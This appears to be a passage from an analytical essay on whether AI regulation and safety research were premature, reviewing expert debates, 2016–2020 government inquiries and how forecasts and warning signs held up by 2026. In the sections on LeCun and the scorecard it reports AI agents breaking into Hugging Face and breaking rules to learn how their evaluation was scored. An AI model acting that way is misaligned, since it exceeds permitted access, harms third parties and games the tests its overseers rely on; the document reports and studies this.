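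By the end, the participants agreed that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an objective and that people must therefore be able to change it. LeCun thought they still differed on how likely people were to accidentally build a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective they could not change. Bengio suggested that a 99.9% chance of solving the problem would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell, which makes the dispute partly about how much risk is acceptable. Bengio did not expect such machines soon, but said it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues". Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, was more optimistic than Russell but still called aligning machines with human values a research challenge. Most of the participants were therefore close to agreement on whether to do the research.

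### A debate without an object

LeCun also wrote in that exchange that until someone had the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". Unlike the claim about domination, this one is about timing, and it could be true even if the danger was real.

Rachel Lomasky, who worked in AI, made a fuller case in 2018 in Cato Unbound's *AI May Teach Us Many Lessons… When It Arrives*. She wrote that it was "far too soon to begin forming policy on AI" because general intelligence was so far away that nobody could tell what form it would take. In her view, people had not settled what "intelligence" meant, which research would lead to it, or whether such machines would have bodies. She argued that legislators had just shown, when they questioned Zuckerberg, that they did not understand Facebook's business, and that they would do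 worse with AI. She wanted to see how AI affected society before anyone made plans to control it.

Lomasky's remarks are limited as evidence because she was contributing to a debate that began when Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a robot named Sophia, so much of the policy at issue concerned the legal status of machines. Her advice on that subject still looks reasonable, because a law on robot citizens needs some idea of what a robot citizen would be. It is weaker as advice about policy in general. She stressed that predictions are "notoriously hard to make", which should have made her less sure that general AI was far off. Waiting to observe the effects on society also leads to the Collingridge dilemma, since by then the technology may be hard to change.

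Russell replied to LeCun that the debate was about something specific. The worry applied to any system that optimises a fixed objective, which in his view covered nearly all of the AI of the day. If developers kept building such systems and made them better at optimising, he argued, people could foresee the trouble without knowing how the systems would work. LeCun replied that existing systems were trained in advance and then ran, with no way to deviate in pursuit of an objective.

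Russell's description gave researchers a specific subject to study, machines that are uncertain about what people want, but it gave legislators much less to work with. It also only partly fits later large language models, because developers first train them to predict text and only afterwards to earn rewards.

### Distraction from present harms

In the same Cato debate, the law professor Ryan Calo said that the questions a humanlike AI would raise were at least a century away. He wanted people to ask instead how the decisions algorithms were already making might erode human rights. Zador called killer robots a distraction from much more serious issues, and Ng told his interviewer in 2015 that job losses were the bigger worry. Weld and Suleyman had said similar things. The science writer Ball (2026) was still making the argument in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction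 from its real problems*.

The argument that concern about distant AI risks distracts from present harms assumes that attention is scarce and that the distant problem takes it from the near one, however far off general AI is. None of these writers measured this effect. The argument also depends heavily on whether the two problems have separate causes. Russell's standard example of a badly chosen objective was a present harm, a social media feed that maximised clicks. Bengio worried that a few companies or governments would gain too much power through AI, and noted that this required no superintelligence. Research on objectives, or limits on concentrated power, could help with both problems, unlike money spent only on hypothetical machines.

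The Next Web's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026) points out that one paragraph of the European Union's AI Act lists disinformation, cyberattacks and major accidents alongside loss of human control.

Etzioni, who surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and proposed his own warning signs in 2020, said that gloomy predictions often ignored AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Russell answered that unmanaged risks can destroy the benefits. After the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, he wrote, Italy abandoned nuclear power and four other European countries announced plans to do so. From 1991 to 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. This history is a good argument for safety engineering, but opponents of regulation could also cite it, because the public reaction to nuclear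 accidents held back a source of clean energy.

### Who changed their minds

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 and began to warn about AI. He said he no longer believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. One of his reasons was that language models seemed to contain far more knowledge than any one person, with far fewer connections than a brain has, so their way of learning might be better than ours. Ng had drawn the opposite conclusion from translation programs in 2015. According to the commentator Doyle, Hinton later put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years at roughly 10 to 20%.

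Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he, too, had shortened his estimate for human-level AI, from decades or even centuries to a few years or decades. The clearest change in both men's views was in how soon they expected it. Bengio had less to retract, because he had already said in 2019 that the research should start.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, gave the most detailed account of a mistake. He had said in a 2009 podcast that superhuman AI might plausibly take thousands of years. He offered some excuses in *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023). Hardly any experts, he wrote, had foreseen what neural networks would do after 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-risk writer he had been arguing with, had expected a revolutionary discovery rather than the same methods on a larger scale. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle that would have let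 him predict what happened.

He nonetheless found a fault in his reasoning. He had thought of himself as radically uncertain, but he had placed the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. He had treated "nobody knows" as "nothing much will happen". Brooks had done the same in 2014, when he cited evidence that all such forecasts were guesses and then confidently forecast a wait of centuries.

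Aaronson also recalled thinking in 2014 that someone could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet, but he dropped the idea because he assumed the experts had a good reason for not trying it. Some of the specialists who commented on his post had also misjudged how AI would progress. Misha Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, wrote that the theory of 2010 had suggested such progress "should have been impossible", and concluded that the field had overestimated both its own theory and the complexity of the human brain. Peter Norvig, co-author with Russell of the standard AI textbook, found some of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts wildly optimistic but trusted them more than his own, because more of Kurzweil's had come true.

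Aaronson decided he had been wrong about how soon powerful AI would come and took a position at OpenAI to work on safety, but he did not become a pessimist or accept all of the argument he had once rejected. He had put the chance of the classic scenario, in which a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal kills everyone, at about 2%, though he thought a catastrophe in which AI played some part was much more likely.

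### Who did not

In September 2026, Ng called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science", according to The Next Web. At a Senate forum in December 2023, he had put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century. That is 10,000 times lower than the 0.1% upper limit Sotala and Yampolskiy gave for the chance of a civilisation-threatening asteroid impact. It is also a very precise estimate, given that in 2015 he said he didn't know when AI might turn evil. Ng now focuses more on motive, saying that the industry stokes fear to win publicity and shape regulation. Companies may well do that, but it would not explain warnings from people such as Hinton who have left them.

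The machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan holds a milder version of this view. Brooks cited his caution about brain simulation in 2014. In an interview, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Jordan called superintelligence a science-fiction term that is harmless to talk about but very harmful once it dominates public debate.

LeCun left Meta and started AMI Labs to build "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that he considers large language models a dead end. In October, Forlini asked him about a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). LeCun said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes,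 the closed environments meant to contain them. He considers such incidents entirely preventable.

He may be right about the sandboxes, but his diagnosis undermines his 2019 argument, in which he compared leaving safeguards out of a powerful machine to building a car without brakes and asked why anyone would be so stupid. By his own account, one of the world's leading AI companies later built poor safeguards. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how their evaluation was scored. The attack on another company's computers was far from a threat to humanity, but the agents carried it out without anyone building in a drive to dominate, as Russell had argued could happen in his coffee robot example.

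LeCun gave further reasons in Seoul on 12 October, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said present AI is not clever enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software development, only reproduces what people already know. He also said that progress comes gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful machine will suddenly appear. His exceptions are important because people use mathematics and software to build AI. Gradual progress would make a warning more likely, but people would still need enough time to act on it. LeCun accepted that safety depends on proper standards, and said that with them, developing AI would be safer than building jets.

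Brooks has kept the most careful account of his own record. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judged that the dated forecasts he made in 2018 had held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He answered "No and yes" to his own question of whether he had seen language models coming, because he had predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 but had no idea what it would be. He thinks people go wrong by assuming that research, hype, deployment and economic change move at the same speed.

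That distinction helps explain how Brooks could be right about slow robots and still not foresee language models. In 2014 he listed dexterous hands or other tools among the things a malevolent machine would need, and he still expects robot hands to be "pathetic" compared with human ones in 2036. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need hands. Brooks now predicts that over the coming decade developers will surround language models with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", though he says nobody has invented those mechanisms yet for most applications.

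## What official inquiries concluded

On 12 October 2016 the White House and a committee of the British House of Commons each published a report on AI. Until then, most claims that a safety measure was premature had been one person's opinion. The White House officials and committee members had to hear from people who disagreed with one another and say what a government should do in the meantime. Neither group recommended broad new rules, but both wanted other work to start at once.

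### The White House report

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across American federal departments, produced *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Its subcommittee on AI drew on five public workshops and a request for comments that received 161 responses, according to Felten and Lyons (2016), two of the officials in charge.

The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. In the covering letter, the president's science adviser and the chief technology officer wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to have broad intelligence equal to a person's within 20 years, or before October 2036.

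The council's own evidence does not justify that much confidence. A footnote to the sentence about consensus gives a range of expert opinion from 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries later. The council also cites Bostrom's survey, with its median date of 2040. An even chance of general AI by 2040 and a less than 10% chance by 2036 would put more than 40 percentage points of probability in the four years between. Another footnote cites a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. The council discounted the early dates because AI researchers had so often been too optimistic, which is a fair reason to move an estimate later but not to be more confident in it. In 1957, for instance, Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, and it took 40 years.

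The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It also gave a reason that did not depend on when superintelligence might arrive. The council said the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best preparation was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

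If this argument works, nobody needs to know when general AI will arrive, so it deserves a closer look. Suppose a measure costs *C* and prevents harm worth *b* from the AI already in use. If the fears are justified, it also prevents further harm worth *B*. A government that dismisses the fears should adopt the measure when *b* > *C*, and a government that accepts them should adopt it when *b* + *B* > *C*. They disagree about any measure for which

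*b* < *C* < *b* + *B*.

The council assumed that hardly any near-term measure fell in that range. This was reasonable for many measures, such as testing software thoroughly, protecting it from hackers and hiring technical staff, which are all worth the money even if AI stays narrow. But research on controlling machines more capable than people is worth little unless such machines are coming. The council recommended some of this research, so it had already given the fears some weight.

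Reporting is harder to judge. The council wanted companies to keep the government informed about their progress, and it noted that competition might make laboratories more secretive. A government that took the fears seriously would have had reason to make reporting compulsory, even if that burdened the companies.

The argument is weakest on the pace of research. The council wanted to increase federal spending on AI research, which was about $1.1 billion in 2015, partly to get "faster progress on AI". It quoted Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, whose biggest worry about AI was that there would not be enough of it. If the fears are justified, faster progress brings the danger sooner and leaves less time for safety research. *B* is then negative, and the two governments may disagree about whether a policy is good.

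Barack Obama made a related argument in an interview with *Wired* that autumn. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the control of advanced AI, quotes him at length in its summary, *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. He thought there was "some prudence" in choosing benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. If it took three or five decades to arrive, he said, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". The benchmarks might give warning, but Obama gave no reason to think it would come early enough.

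The council listed possible milestones on the way to general AI as warning signs and told its subcommittee to track them and report regularly to senior officials. But it set no date for reconsidering its policy and did not say what the government should do when AI reached a milestone, and the administration left office three months later.

### Who asked for what

The council reported a "general consensus" among commenters that broad regulation of AI was inadvisable "at this time". Anyone could respond, so they were not a representative sample. The responses, collected in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), include a truck driver's warning about lost jobs and a one-line joke about welcoming artificial overlords.

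Business groups mostly wanted the government to hold back from regulating. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents more than three million businesses, opposed "unnecessary regulatory obstacles" and asked for more public data. It dismissed fears of rogue AI because, it said, they assume a machine with consciousness and a will of its own. Like Brooks's objection about malevolence, this does not address Bostrom's argument. The Application Developers Alliance, a software industry group, considered existing law sufficient and warned that premature rules would hurt small companies most.

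The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wanted regulators to act "only when and if the prospect of harm becomes realistic enough". It asked for a cost-benefit analysis first, and said officials should avoid alarming language unless the risk could be quantified. This is sensible for familiar products, but a risk cannot be quantified if nobody studies it. The centre also cited OpenAI as proof that the private sector was ahead on safety, quoting its aim to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019.

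The researchers' societies shared the scepticism about superintelligence but asked for more safety measures. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which had over 3,000 members, said that most AI researchers doubted Bostrom's thesis and that nobody should curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". In the same submission, it called research on making AI safer "urgently needed" and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could oversee them. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest computing society, thought superintelligence was decades away and might never come. It wanted standards for testing and monitoring AI systems, and research on how to make them reliable.

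The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre at Oxford, listed four "shovel ready" research topics on controlling advanced AI, in a passage that MIRI reproduces. This directly challenged Littman's view that it was too early to design safeguards. X, a sister company of Google, endorsed a similar list of problems. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI said public money could help researchers work on aligning AI with its users' values before serious problems occurred.

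The groups that disagreed about law had much in common on research, but even the opponents of broad regulation disagreed about what should happen instead. The AAAI opposed blanket laws but wanted legislatures to pass "some reasonable statutes" for particular uses, because "individual cases make bad law". The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, said it was too soon to choose rules on liability and expected the courts to work them out case by case. The council's phrase about a consensus covers both this request to wait and the AAAI's request for early legislation.

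Two further submissions drew opposite conclusions from the state of the technology. The Mercatus Center's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* recommended "prudence, patience" because AI was at a "nascent stage", but did not take into account how long preparation would take. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from a group that campaigns for civil liberties online, said the government "must act quickly" because AI would spread rapidly, while standards and skills take time to develop.

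### The Commons committee

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began its inquiry after the British government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. According to the committee's report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), members hoped to be "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be relevant". They received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 witnesses.

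Some in the industry wanted rules. Mike Wilson of ABB Robotics said standards and legal frameworks were not keeping up with the technology. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, reported a "genuine request from researchers and industries" for legal and ethical governance, so that they could plan. The Law Society pointed out that judges can develop the law only after something has gone wrong, which is expensive and stressful for the people affected.

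The roboticist Rob Buckingham warned against putting "too much red tape" around driverless cars at the wrong time. He wanted to test them openly and regulate once people knew more about the problems. The trade body techUK said over-regulation at this stage could stifle innovation, but it called frameworks for settling legal and ethical questions "vital".

The committee decided it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field", but said in the same sentence that careful scrutiny of AI's ethical, legal and social effects must begin immediately. It did not explain why it was too soon, and its witnesses had given stronger reasons against bad rules than against early ones. The main exception was Buckingham's argument about learning from tests, which applied to a product that engineers could already test on the road.

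The members' main proposal was a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, to set principles and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". This addressed a complaint from the head of the innovation charity Nesta that it was "no-one's job to work out what needs to be done". A permanent body could have noticed when it was no longer too soon to regulate. The government did not create the commission, but in 2017 it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation with a narrower, advisory role.

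### Four more verdicts, 2016–2020

A month before these two reports, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its first report. The panel saw no imminent threat to humanity and thought it misguided to regulate AI in general, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ from one field to another. This objection does not depend on when regulation is introduced.

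In 2018, the House of Lords committee on AI called blanket AI-specific regulation inappropriate "at this stage". The same year, a US House subcommittee on information technology said that a widely accepted standard for measuring the safety of AI products should come before any new rules. In November 2020, the White House issued regulatory guidance, covering only narrow AI, in which it told federal agencies to avoid needlessly hampering innovation.

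| Inquiry | Put off | Recommended at once | When to look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI100, September 2016 | Regulation of AI in general | Technical expertise in government; research on fairness, security and social effects | A new report every five years |
| White House, October 2016 | Broad regulation; policy driven by superintelligence | Research; adapting existing rules; tracking milestones | Regular reports, with no date and no action tied to a milestone |
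| Commons committee, October 2016 | Sector-wide rules | A standing commission; public debate | Continual monitoring, no date |
| Lords committee, April 2018 | Blanket AI-specific rules | A voluntary ethical code; a review of liability law | When regulators or officials find gaps in existing law |
| US House subcommittee, September 2018 | New rules | More research funding; a review of existing law | Once a standard for measuring safety exists |
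| White House guidance, November 2020 | Rules that needlessly hold AI back | Assessing risks, costs and benefits before regulating | Agency plans due in May 2021; nothing on general AI |

The House subcommittee's condition is less firm than it sounds, because companies help write technical standards and the industry could delay regulation by failing to agree on one. AI100 was the only inquiry with a fixed timetable for reconsidering its whole subject. Its second panel, which Littman chaired, reported in 2021 that it had become urgent to think about the harm that widespread use of AI was revealing.

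These inquiries were also not fully independent of one another. The White House report cites the work of the AI100 panel, whose 17 members included the sceptics Brooks, Calo and Etzioni. When an official body consults the same experts as the newspapers, it gives their opinion more authority but adds little evidence for it.

### What their successors decided

In Britain, the Commons committee's successor changed its advice in August 2023 and urged the government to introduce a narrowly focused AI bill that autumn. The government instead set up an institute to test advanced models. In February 2024 another Lords committee said that extensive legislation on large language models would still be premature. In May the Commons committee softened its position, saying the next government should be ready to legislate if existing regulators and voluntary commitments proved inadequate. Labour, which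 won power in July 2024, promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models but had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. That was more than two years after the Commons committee had called for a law, which suggests that even a narrow one takes a long time to produce.

US research policy changed little at first. The National Security Commission on AI's *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020) says that a 2019 update kept most of the government's 2016 research plan and added a strategy on partnerships with industry. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. The order would have had little purpose if officials had not been worried about very capable AI, so those fears were affecting policy by then.

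President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The next month, the science office that had asked for comments in 2016 asked for them again, this time on a plan to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" (NITRD, *Comments Received in Response to*, 2025). It received more than 10,000 responses. The plan, published in July 2025, called for fewer rules, but also for research on controlling and understanding AI systems and for government testing of the most advanced models for national security risks.

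In 2016 government officials were reluctant to regulate AI because they thought the most serious danger was too distant to influence policy. In 2025 they were still reluctant, but because they thought AI was too important to slow down. A warning sign would remove the first objection but could strengthen the second, because more capable systems are also more valuable. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

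## What AI systems came to do, and the warning signs named in advance

The 2016 White House report said people would be able to see general AI coming, and it listed signs to watch for. Etzioni thought so too, and published his own list in February 2020. Enough has happened since to check both lists, along with other statements about what machines could not do.

### The record, 2014 to December 2026

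Games came first. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In December 2017 its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. These systems were still narrow, since a network trained on Go could play only Go.

Language models, which learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text, turned out to be more general. OpenAI's GPT-2 (February 2019) could stay on a subject for several paragraphs. GPT-3 (May 2020) could often do a new task from a few examples in the user's request. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. In March 2023 it reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 in reading and writing and 700 out of 800 in mathematics on the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

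Developers then built software agents, in which a language model runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. In October 2023 researchers released SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports, and the best model fixed about 2% of them. By late 2025 the best agents fixed about 80% of a checked subset of the reports. Another benchmark, MirrorCode, requires agents to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. According to METR (2026), agents could complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks.

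In mathematics, DeepMind's systems solved four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems in July 2024. A year later, systems from DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

AI models became better at hacking during 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, first saw a model take over its small, weakly defended test network in April. In December it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start.

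Household robots lagged far behind other AI systems. In late 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home, and planned to have staff steer it remotely through chores it had not learned. No robot can yet take over a household's cleaning, laundry and tidying as a person could. One likely reason is that language models could be trained on trillions of words from the internet, while recordings of robots handling objects are scarce and expensive to make.

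Judgement in open-ended work has also lagged. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

Comparisons across so many years are rough. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record for 62 AI systems up to August 2026. A common measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a time horizon and an estimate of the computing power used in training. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's programme, so they may share the same errors.

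METR has also revised its set of tasks. Costa compared the seven systems measured on both versions and found a slope of about 1.2 on a logarithmic scale. If one system's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long (2^1.2) on the new one. Some apparent acceleration could therefore come from the revised tasks. This is a serious problem for extrapolating a curve, but much less of one for establishing whether a particular event happened, such as a mathematical proof.

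### The old statements against the record

The table scores statements from 2014–2020, including some by people who wanted early action. Musk, for example, wrote in a comment on the website Edge in November 2014 that he expected serious danger from AI within five years, or ten at most. He soon removed the comment. The table omits Ng's joke about Mars because it makes no claim that can be checked. "Open" means that the speaker's timeframe has not ended.

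| Statement | Date | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver: AI would develop "almost certainly faster than we can legislate it" | September 2014 | The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 and had to add rules for general-purpose models before passing it in 2024 | Largely right |
| Brooks: a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years" | November 2014 | AI agents attacked a company's computers in July 2026, apparently without malice | Cannot be scored, because he gave no test of malevolence |
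| Musk: serious danger within ten years at most | November 2014 | No AI catastrophe by November 2024 | False, though "serious" is vague |
| Ng: human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms" | February 2015 | Larger neural networks closed most of the gap in translation that he gave as evidence | Open, but the evidence for it has failed |
| Schmidt and Thrun: AI "only thrives in narrow, repetitive tasks" | June 2016 | GPT-3 did new language tasks from a few examples in May 2020 | Fair when written, false within four years |
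| Gurkaynak and colleagues: no restrictive law until AI's harms reach a threshold | 2016 | Nobody has defined the threshold | Cannot be scored |
| Scherer: the main advances would come from large companies that regulators could easily find | 2016 | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built the strongest public models | Right |
| White House council: no general AI "for at least decades" | October 2016 | One decade has passed | Open until at least 2036 |
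| Suleyman: decades until AI replaces workers on a large scale | October 2016 | AI writes much of the leading AI companies' code, but has not replaced workers on a large scale | Open, and holding so far |
| LeCun and Zador: intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate | 2019 | Agents broke rules in July 2026 to do well on a test | Not refuted, but less reassuring than it sounded |
| Etzioni: AI is "decades away" from a five-year-old's versatility | February 2020 | Models outdo most adults at mathematics and coding, but robots handle objects worse than a child does | Open, and depends on how much weight physical skill gets |

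Schmidt and Thrun described the machines of their day fairly well. If they meant the description as a reason to relax, they were wrong to assume it would stay accurate. Most of the forecasts can't be judged yet because they look decades ahead. A minister who had to decide on a law in 2016 could not have waited until 2036 to learn whether the council was right. Warning signs are attractive because they might settle the matter earlier.

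### The milestones of 2016

The White House council asked researchers at its workshops how a government could recognise that general AI might be approaching. Their answers, which MIRI quotes, amount to three rival theories of how the field would advance. Some expected individual systems to handle a gradually wider range of tasks. Others expected separate methods to merge. The rest expected neither and pointed to particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, which means applying what a system learned in one task to others. Because the theories compete, a government could not measure progress towards general AI by counting how many of the milestones had been reached.

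The researchers who expected AI's abilities to widen gradually looked for a single system that could do broader, less structured tasks. Their example was a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person. An official watching for that robot would not have seen one in ten years. But ChatGPT, which from late 2022 could draft a letter, explain a poem and write a short program, fits the general description. Whether the milestone was reached therefore depends on whether the example or the description defines it.

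Merging methods would produce a single technique that could handle a wider range of problems than any before it. Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design for translating text, in June 2017. By the end of 2020 researchers were also using versions of it to classify images and predict protein shapes. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, one transformer that could caption pictures, play Atari games and control a robot arm. The end of 2020 seems a fair date for this milestone. A sceptic could reply that the council wrote of "progressive unification", which has no defined end point, and that several leading systems still combine a neural network with older search methods.

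Transfer learning arrived at about the same time. The council described the goal as an algorithm whose result people could apply broadly to new uses. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a language network trained once on general text, which other developers could adapt to many tasks with a little extra training. GPT-3 often needed no extra training. One could also date the milestone to 2014 or earlier, when computer-vision researchers were already adapting networks trained to label photographs, but that would make it too early to be useful.

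Two of the three milestones came within about four years of the report, so officials who trusted them had reason by 2020 to reconsider the estimate of "at least decades". Obama had spoken of seeing general AI coming over three or five decades. The early arrival of the milestones does not prove him wrong, since the researchers may have chosen poor indicators of how far away general AI is.

### Etzioni's canaries

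Etzioni was then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. His article in *MIT Technology Review*, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization", called the warning signs canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. That October he explained his reasons to the philosopher John Etchemendy in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020): he was tired of speculation and wanted a more empirical test. If one of the signs appeared, AI was a lot closer than people had thought; otherwise the danger remained hypothetical and "decades, maybe even centuries out".

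He excluded victories at games, because engineers had done most of the problem framing. He also excluded the full Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, because a machine that passed would already be at human level.

One proposed warning sign, or "canary", was machines that formulate their own learning problems, which Etchemendy considered the best of the canaries. Etzioni thought "machine learning" was a misnomer because people chose the problem, labelled the data and defined success, and the machine did only the last step. He compared the machines to baby penguins that eat fish their parents have caught and chewed. A person learning to drive, by contrast, makes a plan, picks weak points to practise and learns from the instructor.

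By 2025 researchers in China had trained a language model that improved by writing its own programming exercises, solving them and learning from the results, with no exercises written by people. Agents could also design and run machine-learning experiments, and choose the data for them. On a lenient reading, Etzioni's warning sign appeared in 2025. A stricter reading would require the machine to have its own reason to learn something and good judgment about what is worth learning. Mythos 5's poor choice of success measures counts against it on the stricter reading, and METR thought the model probably could not "fully and reliably automate" advanced research projects lasting several weeks. Etzioni's examples support both readings, because his learner driver has a personal motive as well as a study plan.

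Etzioni named AI that drove as well as people as a warning sign. Limited self-driving cars would not count, though he wanted companies to deploy them as soon as they reduced accidents. He told Etchemendy in an interview that fully autonomous cars were "further away than we think". A week after the interview appeared, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, opened its service to the public in part of Phoenix. In 2025, Waymo's researchers reported that its cars had around 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over about 57 million miles than a benchmark for human drivers.

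By that measure the cars were better than human drivers where they operated. But they drove only in areas the company had prepared, and remote workers could guide them in confusing situations. A person who learns to drive in Phoenix can usually manage in an unfamiliar town. Whether this warning sign has appeared depends on whether "human-level" refers to safety on a given road or to the range of roads a driver can handle.

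**AI doctors.** Etzioni's AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors, with abilities close to a human doctor's across a wide range of tasks. In a Google study published in *Nature* in 2025, actors playing patients consulted either AMIE, a medical chatbot, or a primary care doctor by text. Specialist doctors rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. This is good evidence that a machine can conduct a written consultation, but doctors seldom work that way. The actors were not ill, and AMIE could not examine them. Etzioni did not say whether his AI doctor had to examine patients by hand or take responsibility for mistakes. If it needs a licence, regulators could keep this warning sign from appearing until long after machines had the skill.

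Etzioni told Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa did not know. Etzioni thought that a program unable to tell what "it" referred to was not about to take over the world, but that a "substantive dialogue on a rich topic" with Alexa would be a canary, or early warning sign.

Sentences like the one about the trophy, in which a pronoun's meaning depends on knowledge of the world, are called Winograd schemas. In 2019 researchers at Etzioni's institute had already reported a model that got about 90% of a standard set right. They suspected that flaws in such tests inflated the scores, so the result was weak evidence that the model had this knowledge.

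By most people's standards, the sign appeared with ChatGPT in November 2022, less than three years after the article. A more cautious judge could date it to GPT-4 in March 2023. Etzioni had told Etchemendy that he would begin a serious Turing test by giving the program the whole SAT, including the essay. GPT-4 did well on the two main sections, but the exam board had by then dropped the optional essay for most students. A very literal judge could date the sign to 2025, when Amazon put a large language model into Alexa itself.

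One can still deny that any of these conversations are substantive. Etzioni said that GPT-3, however fluent its text, did not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. But if "substantive" requires an inner understanding that no conversation can demonstrate, nobody could ever observe this sign, so it would be useless as a warning.

Etzioni was right in October 2020 that none of his warning signs, which he called canaries, had appeared. By December 2026 the dialogue sign had appeared, on any practical reading, and the others had appeared in part. His article required only one, because he wrote of what would follow "if and when a canary 'collapses'".

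### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, answered Etzioni's article in 2020 almost paragraph by paragraph. He thought it unfair to call Bostrom's question speculative and Etzioni's empirical, since Etzioni was also guessing which abilities would come first. He offered GPT-2 as a counterexample to the penguins, because its developers had trained it on a large part of the internet and given it little other help.

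Kokotajlo nevertheless agreed with much of the list. He accepted that a machine that could formulate its own learning problems would be a real warning sign, and guessed that it "probably won't happen in the next ten years". On the lenient reading it took about five, which would mean that even someone alarmed about AI had underestimated its speed. On the strict reading it has not happened yet, and his ten years end in 2030.

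His main objection was that if each canary means human-level AI is close, its fall is a bad time to start work that may take many years. He compared Etzioni's plan to cutting a public health agency's budget because any pandemic will start with a local outbreak, then restoring the money once the outbreak appears. Covid-19 was spreading as he wrote. The comparison works because the agency needs trained staff before the outbreak. It would be weaker for a measure that people could put together in weeks.

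### A more systematic method

Both lists came from people's impressions of what was difficult. A year after Etzioni's article, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a procedure for choosing warning signs. Experts first list what current methods cannot do, and each limitation becomes a milestone. They then map the milestones, drawing an arrow from one to another wherever progress on the first would help with the second. A milestone becomes a canary, or warning sign, if it has many outgoing arrows or lies on the only route to something important.

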